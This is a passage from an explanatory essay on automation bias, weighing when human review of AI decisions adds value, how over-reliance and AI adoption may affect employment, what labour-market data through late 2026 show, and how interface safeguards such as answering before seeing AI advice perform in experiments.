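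A stronger reason for review is that people may have information the AI lacks. The classic example is the psychologist Paul Meehl's broken-leg case. A formula may correctly predict that someone goes to the cinema every week, but a reviewer who learns that the cinema-goer has just broken a leg should overrule it. The radiology experiment supports this, because clinical history that the AI didn't have made the radiologists more accurate. In the fact-checking experiment, people correctly judged about 62% of the statements on which the AI could do no better than guess.

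But reviewers can also mistake an ordinary case for an exception. According to Campagner and colleagues, when the AI is more accurate than the person, combining the two succeeds only if people who overrule the AI are right more often than wrong. Doctors did not meet this condition in four of the seven clinical studies. The advantage of knowing something the AI doesn't can also be temporary. If a hospital gives the AI the clinical history as well, the radiologist has less to add, although some information, such as how a patient looks and talks, may be hard to record.

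Some decisions require a value judgement, which the formula cannot score because there is no agreed right answer. Virginia's judges, for example, showed leniency to young defendants, but the same discretion let them treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same high scores. A legislature could write leniency for young people into the rule itself, so that it applied to all young defendants and the public could see it. This works for values that people can state in advance, but less well for mercy in a case nobody foresaw, where the case for a human decision-maker is stronger.

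People may also want someone to appeal to. This is a good reason to have human reviewers, but they do not have to review every decision before it takes effect. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. Ten of the people it wronged appeal, along with 30 people whose decisions were right. The AI's accuracy on these 40 cases is only 75%. With the same *d* and *f* as before, the reviewer corrects three errors and spoils fewer than one right answer. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions would correct six errors and spoil about 20 right answers, and it would take 25 times as many reviews.

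Appeals miss errors that nobody has a reason or an opportunity to challenge, such as when an AI ranks a job applicant too low for a recruiter to see. A person who wrongly receives a benefit is unlikely to complain, and an appeal may come too late for a patient with a missed cancer. People who appeal also need a reviewer with the power to act and access to the evidence, which the subpostmasters in the Horizon scandal rarely had.

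## How reliance on AI could lead to lost jobs

An employer who finds that human review of AI advice adds nothing has a reason to stop paying for it, which is the fifth premise of the argument. Whether the reviewers then lose their jobs depends on what other work there is for them.

Economists often study this question using a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which a job is a set of tasks. A claims handler, for example, reads forms, checks documents, telephones customers and settles disputes. Automation takes over some tasks and leaves the rest to people. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from an American economic research organisation, describes two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand because machines do what people used to do. The productivity effect raises it because firms that produce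 more cheaply can sell more, and they still need people for the remaining tasks. New tasks that suit people better than machines also raise demand for labour. In this model, automation always lowers workers' share of the value of output, but it lowers the demand for labour only if the displacement effect is stronger.

The productivity effect can be very small. Suppose an insurer pays people $100 to process a claim, and an AI can do it for $98. Switching to the AI removes as much human work as it would if the AI cost $10, but it saves $2 per claim instead of $90. That leaves little to pass on to customers or spend on other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. An AI only slightly better than people can therefore be worse for employment than an excellent one. Over-reliance can also make a loss look like a small gain. If the AI makes unnoticed errors that cost $5 per claim,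 the true cost is $103, which is $3 more than the insurer paid people to do the work.

The strength of the productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose a team of ten writes 100 reports a week, and AI then lets each person write more.

| Reports that customers want each week | People needed if AI doubles output per person | People needed if AI raises output per person by half |
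|---|---|---|
| 120 (weak demand) | 6 | 8 |
| 300 (strong demand) | 15 | 20 |

If output per person doubles, the team stays the same size only when customers want twice as many reports. Four people lose their jobs if demand is weak, and the team hires five more if demand is strong.

### Would the job have gone anyway?

To separate job losses caused by automation bias from those caused by the AI's real ability, one can ask whether each job would still have been lost if everyone had judged the AI correctly. Suppose the manager of a ten-person team believes that AI has doubled output, when output has risen by only 50% after people correct the AI's errors. If demand is weak, the team needs eight people but the manager keeps six. Two of the four lost jobs are due to the AI's real ability and two to the manager's mistake. If demand is strong, the team needs ten more people but the manager hires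 only five, so the same mistake prevents five jobs from being created, even though no one is dismissed.

Judging AI correctly can also end jobs, because people who underrate AI keep more work for humans. In a variant of Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, workers believe that an AI succeeds 60% of the time when the true figure is 65%. They do more tasks by hand than they would if they knew the true figure.

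Automation bias could lead to lost jobs because reviewers who always agree with the AI may seem dispensable, and managers who overrate the AI may cut staff too early. The loss of junior work may also leave fewer people able to check the AI.

### Reviewers who only agree

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to the person or AI that can do it at the lowest cost, including an allowance for the risk of errors. Unless a rule requires some human involvement, the cheapest option gets the whole task, so a small change in costs can move the entire task from people to AI. By the same logic, an organisation would drop a reviewer who adds to the cost without reducing the risk.

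Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 decisions, each error costs $400, and reviewing all 1,000 decisions costs $3,000. A careful reviewer who corrects 30 errors and spoils 18 right answers saves $4,800, which is more than the review costs. A reviewer who trusts the AI too much might correct five errors and spoil two right answers, saving only $1,200. This reviewer costs more than they save, so automation bias leads the employer to cut the job, perhaps without ever learning that a careful reviewer would have been worth the money.

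The weakest premise in this argument is that careful review would have been worth paying for. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, even the careful reviewer would lower accuracy, so the job would be lost anyway. As AI becomes more accurate, automation bias can less often be the reason a reviewer loses their job.

Employers could try to make reviewers more careful instead of dismissing them. But according to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), firms often encourage workers to overestimate an AI, even though workers who do so put in less effort than the firm wants. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that as an AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people an incentive to oversee it effectively. An employer might therefore give up on review even with an accurate view of the AI.

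*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a model by Athey and others in which workers put less effort into finding useful information when an AI usually makes the decisions. If that information is valuable enough, the employer does better by letting the person decide, even if the AI makes better predictions.

Careful reviewers can also lose their jobs. Each time an expert corrects an AI, the correction can become training data for the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". One expert who refuses to make corrections gains little, because a competitor will make them for pay. These experts lose work because they are good at catching errors, not because of automation bias.

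### Managers who overrate the AI

A manager may see how quickly an AI produces drafts but not how long staff spend correcting them, and may cut jobs before the errors become apparent. The weakest premise of this argument is that managers generally overrate AI. In one profession where researchers have tested this, managers underrated it.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, asking them to estimate what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a computer could do. Three-quarters of the advisers, chosen at random, then saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, which ranged from 57% for auditors to 100% for tax clerks. The advisers' own estimates had been significantly lower.

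Employers who saw the official figures raised their estimates and expected higher revenue and profits. They did not change their plans to hire or dismiss staff, and data on job advertisements showed no change either. Fees for tax advice in Germany are largely fixed, so Brüll and colleagues think the employers expected to earn more by having their clerks serve more clients.

However, the official figures measure what is technically possible rather than what works in an office, so employers who thought that clerks were less than 100% replaceable may have been right. Tax firms also had little reason to plan dismissals because they had struggled for years to find junior staff. AI has improved a great deal since the survey. The results are good evidence that employers do not always overrate AI or cut jobs when they learn that it can do more, but they are weak evidence about industries where staff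 are easy to replace.

A manager who cuts jobs too early may notice the mistake and hire again, so some of these losses should be temporary for the employer, though they may last longer for the people dismissed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research on earlier layoffs in which workers suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

### When junior work disappears

Junior staff often learn by doing the routine work that employers find easiest to automate. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) says a firm builds up "capability debt" when it maintains its output by weakening the skills, review capacity and apprenticeships it will need later. The firm looks just as productive until it needs experienced staff whom it has not trained.

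Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate, so it eventually settles at

*experience = (yearly hours of real work + yearly hours of simulated practice) ÷ share of experience lost each year.*

Someone who works 1,000 hours a year and loses 10% of their experience each year eventually levels off at the equivalent of 10,000 hours of experience. If AI does half of the work, their experience falls to 5,000 hours. In the model, the cost of checking an AI's output is inversely proportional to the checker's experience, so at the same wage, the cost of a check rises from $50 to $100. Adding 300 hours of simulated practice a year would raise experience to 8,000 hours and lower the cost to about $63.

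The weakest part of this route is the assumption that newcomers can learn to check AI's work only by doing the tasks AI takes over. Never-skilling, where people never learn a skill in the first place, is a real risk when AI supplies finished answers. But Catalini and colleagues themselves expect that AI could create practice exercises that are more efficient than traditional education or chance experience at work.

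Automation bias may also have little to do with the loss of junior jobs. A rival can hire a junior whose training another firm paid for, so each firm may prefer to let others do the training, even if all of them know exactly what AI can and cannot do. If experienced checkers then become scarce, their pay may rise, which benefits those who remain but makes checking more expensive.

### When checking costs more than the work

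The cost of checking is central to the rest of Catalini and colleagues' model. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking depends on people, and is

*cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience.*

A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. Tasks can be divided into four kinds by comparing the two costs.

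| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than a worker** | "Safe Industrial Zone" | "Runaway Risk Zone" |
| **AI costs more than a worker** | "Human Artisan Zone" | "Pure Tacit Zone" |

As AI gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap enough to automate. If people become less experienced at the same time, checking the AI's work gets more expensive. More and more tasks then end up in the Runaway Risk Zone, where AI can do the work but nobody can afford to check it. The amount of AI work that people can verify then limits useful output.

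Firms may still profit from using AI for these tasks. Suppose a worker does a task for $50 without serious mistakes. An AI does it for $1, and a check that catches every mistake costs $60. One time in 100, the AI makes a mistake that does $10,000 of damage. The firm pays $2,000 of that, and other people pay the rest. Unchecked AI costs the firm $21 on average ($1 plus 1% of $2,000), so the firm replaces the worker and skips the check. Including other people's losses, unchecked AI costs $101 on average, about twice as much as the worker. The firm has judged the AI correctly, but it still replaces the worker because other people pay for most of the damage.

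Firms may also use a second AI to check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that if the two systems share blind spots, the second will approve many of the first one's mistakes, and the firm will become more confident without good reason. If the firm dismisses its human checkers because of these approvals, they will have lost their jobs partly because the firm overrated AI.

The model probably exaggerates how much human checking limits the economy. It counts only checked AI work as productive, although an unchecked AI that is right 95% of the time would be useful for many tasks. Human checking is also scarce partly by definition, because Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check a computer can carry out, such as running a test on software, as automated work. They did not use data to estimate whether the cost of checking is rising, or how quickly.

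### Cutting too many jobs without misjudging the AI

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe how firms could cut too many jobs even when they know how well AI works and foresee the effect of every layoff. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all of the saving but shares the loss of that worker's spending with its competitors.

Suppose seven firms pay workers $100 per task, and AI does the same task for $30, saving $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and they used to spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces workers' income by $70 and the industry's sales by $35, but the firm that automated it loses only $5 of those sales. The cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest.

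Each firm automates until this extra cost reaches $65 ($70 − $5), which happens at 65% of its tasks. If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximise their combined profit, they would stop at $35 ($70 − $35), or 35% of tasks. Compared with no automation, automating 35% of tasks would raise profit by about $6 per original job, while automating 65% would raise it by less than $2. Workers and owners both lose from the additional automation, but a firm that holds back alone does even worse, because its rivals' layoffs still reduce its sales and it doesn't save on its own wages.

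More competition widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for all of them together. In this example, a firm with no competitors would automate 35% of its tasks, the best rate for all firms together, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70%. More productive AI also widens the gap, since each firm automates more to win customers from the others and their efforts cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining would narrow the gap and that a universal basic income would leave it unchanged. A tax of $30 per automated task would close it in this example.

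If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, and firms would automate too little instead of too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, given what happened to workers in earlier layoffs. They also argue that including other industries would make the problem look worse, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all of them. But a model with more industries would also count what owners spend and invest elsewhere, which their basic model leaves out. They present the trap as a weakness in how competitive markets work and do not claim that it is already causing a crisis. If the trap did cause one, teaching managers and reviewers to judge AI better would not save the jobs.

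### How AI could create work for people

Checking an AI is also work. After seeing the official estimates, the German tax advisers expected new tasks in legal technology, compliance and the use of AI, and they were more likely to plan training for their staff. But these were only expectations, and firms could give the new tasks to existing employees instead of hiring.

Checking AI's work usually replaces only part of the human work that AI removes, because employers would rarely use AI if checking took as long as doing the work. If a report takes ten hours to write and two hours to check, having AI write it removes eight hours of human work. Customers would have to want five times as many reports to keep the total hours the same. That is possible for services such as legal advice, which high prices have kept most people from buying, but less likely for tax returns, since most people need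 only one a year.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) shows the importance of demand in a simulated labour market of 300 people and 25 firms. AI systems applied for jobs alongside the people, at 70% of the human wage. When customers responded weakly to lower prices, adding AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points. When they responded most strongly, unemployment rose by 0.3 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. AI did about a third of the work in both cases, but with strong demand the firms grew enough to keep nearly everyone employed.

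Cheaper AI also displaced fewer people in the simulation, as the idea of so-so automation would suggest. Unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points when AI cost as much as a person and by 4.1 points when it cost 30% less, because the saving led firms to expand. Fofanah chose the simulation's numbers as illustrations and kept wages fixed, so the results are not forecasts for any real economy.

Legal responsibility can keep people in work even if demand is weak. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models rate 2,087 work activities by how well AI could do them and how much harm a failure could cause. They combined the ratings into an automation index, on which data scientists scored about 0.70. An activity could score no more than 0.3 if a failure might lead to a lawsuit, and it scored 0 if a failure might injure or kill someone. They suggest that pay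 will increasingly depend on a person's capacity to carry this kind of risk, an effect they call a "Compliance Premium".

The limits of 0.3 and 0 are assumptions, so the index is not evidence that liability protects jobs to this extent. Risk ratings give the idea some support. On the activities where the language models disagreed most, experts in law and management rated the risk at 2.86 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 from the models. Managers who are wary of liability may therefore keep people in jobs that AI could do.

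A law that requires human review affects jobs more directly. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, a minimum human share keeps people involved even when AI alone would be cheaper. But the number of jobs depends on how long each review must take. If the law requires only a signature, one person could approve a thousand decisions a day and keep the job without ever changing any of them.

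## What the employment record shows so far

US employment figures for late 2026 show no mass loss of jobs to AI. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the unemployment rate was 4.0% that month. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. AI is not an obvious cause of the losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and government lost 12,000, while several other industries grew.

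The low unemployment rate is only mildly reassuring. It fell by a tenth of a point because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it leaves out anyone who loses a job to AI and then stops looking.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

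Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps its own count of announced job cuts. The November and year-to-date figures for AI come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's data.

| 2026 | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
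| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 21% |

The 16-fold rise in job cuts attributed to AI between October and November does not reflect an equal improvement in AI's ability to replace people. A few large companies can determine a month's total, and some of the cuts they announce are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). AI's share of the total has also grown partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts of all kinds than in the same months of 2025. But Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm observes that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI as a reason for cuts, as well as technology companies (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

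These counts can be too high because a company chooses which reason to give. Investors may prefer to hear that a firm is automating rather than that it overhired or that its sales are falling. Some firms also cut staff to pay for AI, even though AI has not taken over their work. Challenger said in April that the money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs.

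Counts of layoffs blamed on AI can also be too low. Goldman's count includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it misses firms that freeze hiring or don't replace people who leave. Goldman also used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026. That is roughly twice the average monthly count of layoffs, although the two figures measure different things. In August the bank described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The industries include marketing, graphic design and customer service.

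AI has created jobs too. Goldman estimates that since 2022, construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the normal trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and copywriters who have been dismissed are unlikely to get them.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

If employers respond to AI by not hiring, the effect should appear first among people looking for their first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using earlier ratings of how much a language model could help with each occupation's tasks.

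Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had grown like the others, they would have had 110 young workers at the end for every 100 at the start, instead of 89. That is a shortfall of 19% (1 − 89 ÷ 110). In July 2025 the same calculation gave 15%.

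Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring. They were no more likely than before to leave or lose exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its chatbot, Claude, to do. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tended to hand the whole task to the AI. The researchers did not find this pattern where people mainly used AI to help with work they still did themselves.

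This fits the fear that junior work will disappear, along with the training it provides. But it doesn't show that employers misjudged AI, because a firm that believes AI can do a junior analyst's work will hire fewer junior analysts whether or not that belief is correct.

The table compares young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth, using firms with records going back to 2018. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the gap between the two groups changes when they adjust for some of these differences.

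| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Suitability for remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The last figure could be due to chance. Which row to believe depends on why graduate jobs have done badly. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' education and employers now want fewer of them, adjusting for degrees removes an effect wrongly attributed to AI. If AI has reduced demand for the knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

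Government data give a more serious reason for caution. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, where it could be due to chance. ADP's records include too many large firms and too many workers in exposed occupations to represent the whole country. The 19% shortfall may therefore be accurate for ADP's clients but much too high for the United States.

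### Interest rates and earlier over-hiring

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, which sells AI, blame rising interest rates for the decline in exposed occupations. The US central bank began raising rates steeply in March 2022. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April of that year, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and then fell sharply. Nearly half of the fall in young people's employment in two prominent exposed occupations, software engineering and customer service, had happened by June 2023, when few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot.

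They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem for the young alone. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or loses a job for a year, everyone gets a year older and no 22-year-olds are left. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while each older group stays the same size because as many people age into it as age out. Exposed occupations had the steepest fall in hiring, so they would show this effect most strongly even if AI did not cause that fall.

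Fortune (2026) lists other explanations that critics have offered, including over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The over-hiring explanation is easier to test because technology jobs can be left out of the analysis. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changed the estimate for young workers, and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller.

Interest rates are harder to rule out. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that rates affect employment overall but doubted that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. Adjusting for interest rates made almost no difference to their results, but the measure they used relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may be a poor guide to how higher rates affected software firms or banks.

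The timing since 2023 is better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic but had returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and young people's employment in them has since fallen about 17 points further behind. Interest rates and the end of the boom could plausibly explain much of the early decline, but they do not explain well why the gap grew from 15% to 19% between the summers of 2025 and 2026.

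### Records that show little or no effect

Job advertisements give a different picture. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) compared advertisements for occupations more and less exposed to AI. The gap between them opened before ChatGPT's release and stopped growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior roles moved roughly in parallel. The economists concluded that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but was not the main driver.

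These results are hard to reconcile with the payroll records, but they don't directly contradict them. An employer can advertise a junior role and then hire a 30-year-old or nobody. The advertising data also end in 2025, while the payroll records run to June 2026.

Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They thought 2026 might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to detect an effect. They also found no significant rise when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. However, a graduate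 who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, so unemployment can stay level while young people lose access to occupations exposed to AI.

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how workers are spread across occupations. Brookings explains that if AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. The Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widely used. It found no relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October 2026 update again found no clear link.

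The losses that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe would barely show up in a measure of the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of their sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of jobs. An 11% fall in young workers' employment in those jobs is about 0.6% of all employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). The Yale series is therefore good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about people starting their careers.

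Denmark offers a more direct test, because Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could link workers' use of AI to detailed official records. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 study found that AI had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to exclude large effects. Workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor destroyed more jobs than others. Young workers' employment did fall in Denmark, but AI did not explain the fall when Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes at workplaces that had adopted it with changes elsewhere.

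This is the best evidence that the same decline could have happened without AI, but it has two important limits. The Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks alone. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any effect they share, as would happen if every firm hired fewer juniors because it expected AI to replace them soon.

Students seem to have reacted already. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment data from colleges. This will reduce the supply of junior programmers around 2030, whatever the demand from employers. It will also make the payroll data harder to interpret, since a fall in the number of young programmers could come from a shortage of applicants.

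### Cuts made in expectation of AI

Managers who overrate AI may cut jobs before it can do the work. In December 2025 Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives around the world for Harvard Business Review. About 60% said their organisation had already reduced its headcount in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

The survey shows that many managers acted on a forecast, but not that the forecast was wrong. AI has improved a great deal since, and an executive who cut a support team in late 2025 expecting better systems may have been right by the following autumn. Other employers have been more cautious. In the New York Fed's surveys of firms in its region, significantly more firms reported retraining workers in exposed occupations than reducing hiring.

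Employers' regret over redundancies may be evidence that they overestimated AI. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, 39% of business leaders said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of those said they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits from the idea that companies plan badly. Some leaders could also have meant that they dismissed the wrong people, not that they overestimated the AI.

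Only a few reversals have enough public detail to examine. The two best known are from 2025:

- **Commonwealth Bank of Australia** announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice assistant, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not properly considered all the relevant business needs.
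- **Klarna**, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again but kept the assistant.

The Australian case looks more like a failure to weigh contrary evidence, because the bank could have counted its own calls. But the bank misjudged how much work the assistant would save, and nobody there had accepted a wrong answer from it. Klarna's case looks like an ordinary business decision to accept worse service to save money, which the company later reconsidered. Neither is automation bias in the strict sense, which concerns reliance on a system's output rather than a manager's opinion of the system.

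Two cases cannot show how common such mistakes are. Reversals reach the news when a company is well known or a union objects, but a firm that quietly rehires staff or accepts worse service leaves no public record.

### Jobs that involve reviewing AI output

If people were losing jobs because they agreed with an AI, the losses should appear in occupations where people check its work. Radiology, translation and content moderation have used AI for years, and employment in the three fields has moved in different directions.

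Radiologists have prospered since 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because AI would soon read scans better. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. Demand for scans has grown, and besides reading them, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and take legal responsibility for the result. In terms of the economists' model, AI took over some of the tasks and demand for the others grew. These figures don't measure how carefully radiologists check the AI, and a radiologist who deferred to it every day could still keep the job.

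Translators have done worse. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets where people took up Google Translate at different rates. In 2025 they estimated that machine translation had eliminated or prevented about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Many remaining translators now correct machine drafts, usually at a lower rate per word than for a fresh translation. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, more than a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, although those who had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

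Some clients have dropped the human reviewer and publish machine translations unedited. This resembles the last step in the argument that automation bias leads to job loss, but these clients may have judged correctly that a rough translation of a product manual is good enough. The employment figures don't show which clients made that judgement and which failed to notice serious errors.

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often after software has flagged them. In 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it moved work to other offices and relied more on AI. The company said automated systems made more than 85% of its removals for rule-breaking. However, moving work to another country removes local jobs even without AI. Contractors employ many moderators, and platforms publish little about their numbers or pay, so it is hard to say how the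 occupation as a whole has changed.

None of the studies described here isolates automation bias as a cause of job loss. Payroll records, layoff announcements and surveys of executives don't show how often reviewers corrected an AI's mistakes before their employer cut the work. A direct test would require that information from many employers. For example, an experiment could train reviewers at a randomly chosen group of insurance offices to catch more of an AI's errors, and leave reviewers at other offices using the same AI untrained. If the untrained offices later cut more reviewing jobs, the difference would be an estimate of how many jobs were lost to automation bias.

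## Safeguards in the design of the tools

Designers can try to reduce over-reliance by changing when an AI's advice appears, what information comes with it, or what users expect from it. Users who become suspicious of an AI in general also reject its right answers, so a good test of a safeguard has to measure under-reliance too.

### Answering first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes users think before they can accept AI advice. In the best-known version, users give their own answer first. Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, and 75% of the time it picked the right ingredient to replace. Some workers saw its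 suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing workers to think before accepting AI advice cut over-reliance by a quarter, but those who saw wrong advice still did much worse than workers without AI. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, the fall in over-reliance could have been due to chance.

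Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy, probably because it also led people to reject correct advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that people given correct advice chose correctly about 72% of the time when the advice appeared at once and 67% of the time with forcing. At those rates, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by two or three percentage points.

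Workers rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Workers who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse when it was wrong, so users' ratings are a poor guide to which design protects them.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft based on it. One prompt asked them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked what would change if a key step were different. People missed the fewest errors with the assumptions prompt and the most with the what-if prompt, yet they rated the what-if prompt as more helpful. The differences between each prompt and no prompt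 could have been due to chance.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

A tool can also hold back its advice until the user asks for it or gives an answer that differs from it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested both designs in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026). Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

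In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's verdict, and did so for 27% of the pairs. They followed the verdicts they asked for more readily than those that appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right. They seemed to do better when it was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

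In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from their own. The table converts the published percentages into errors per 1,000 decisions.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Advice always shown | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right, person was wrong | 56 | 40 |
| AI was wrong, person gave the same answer | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

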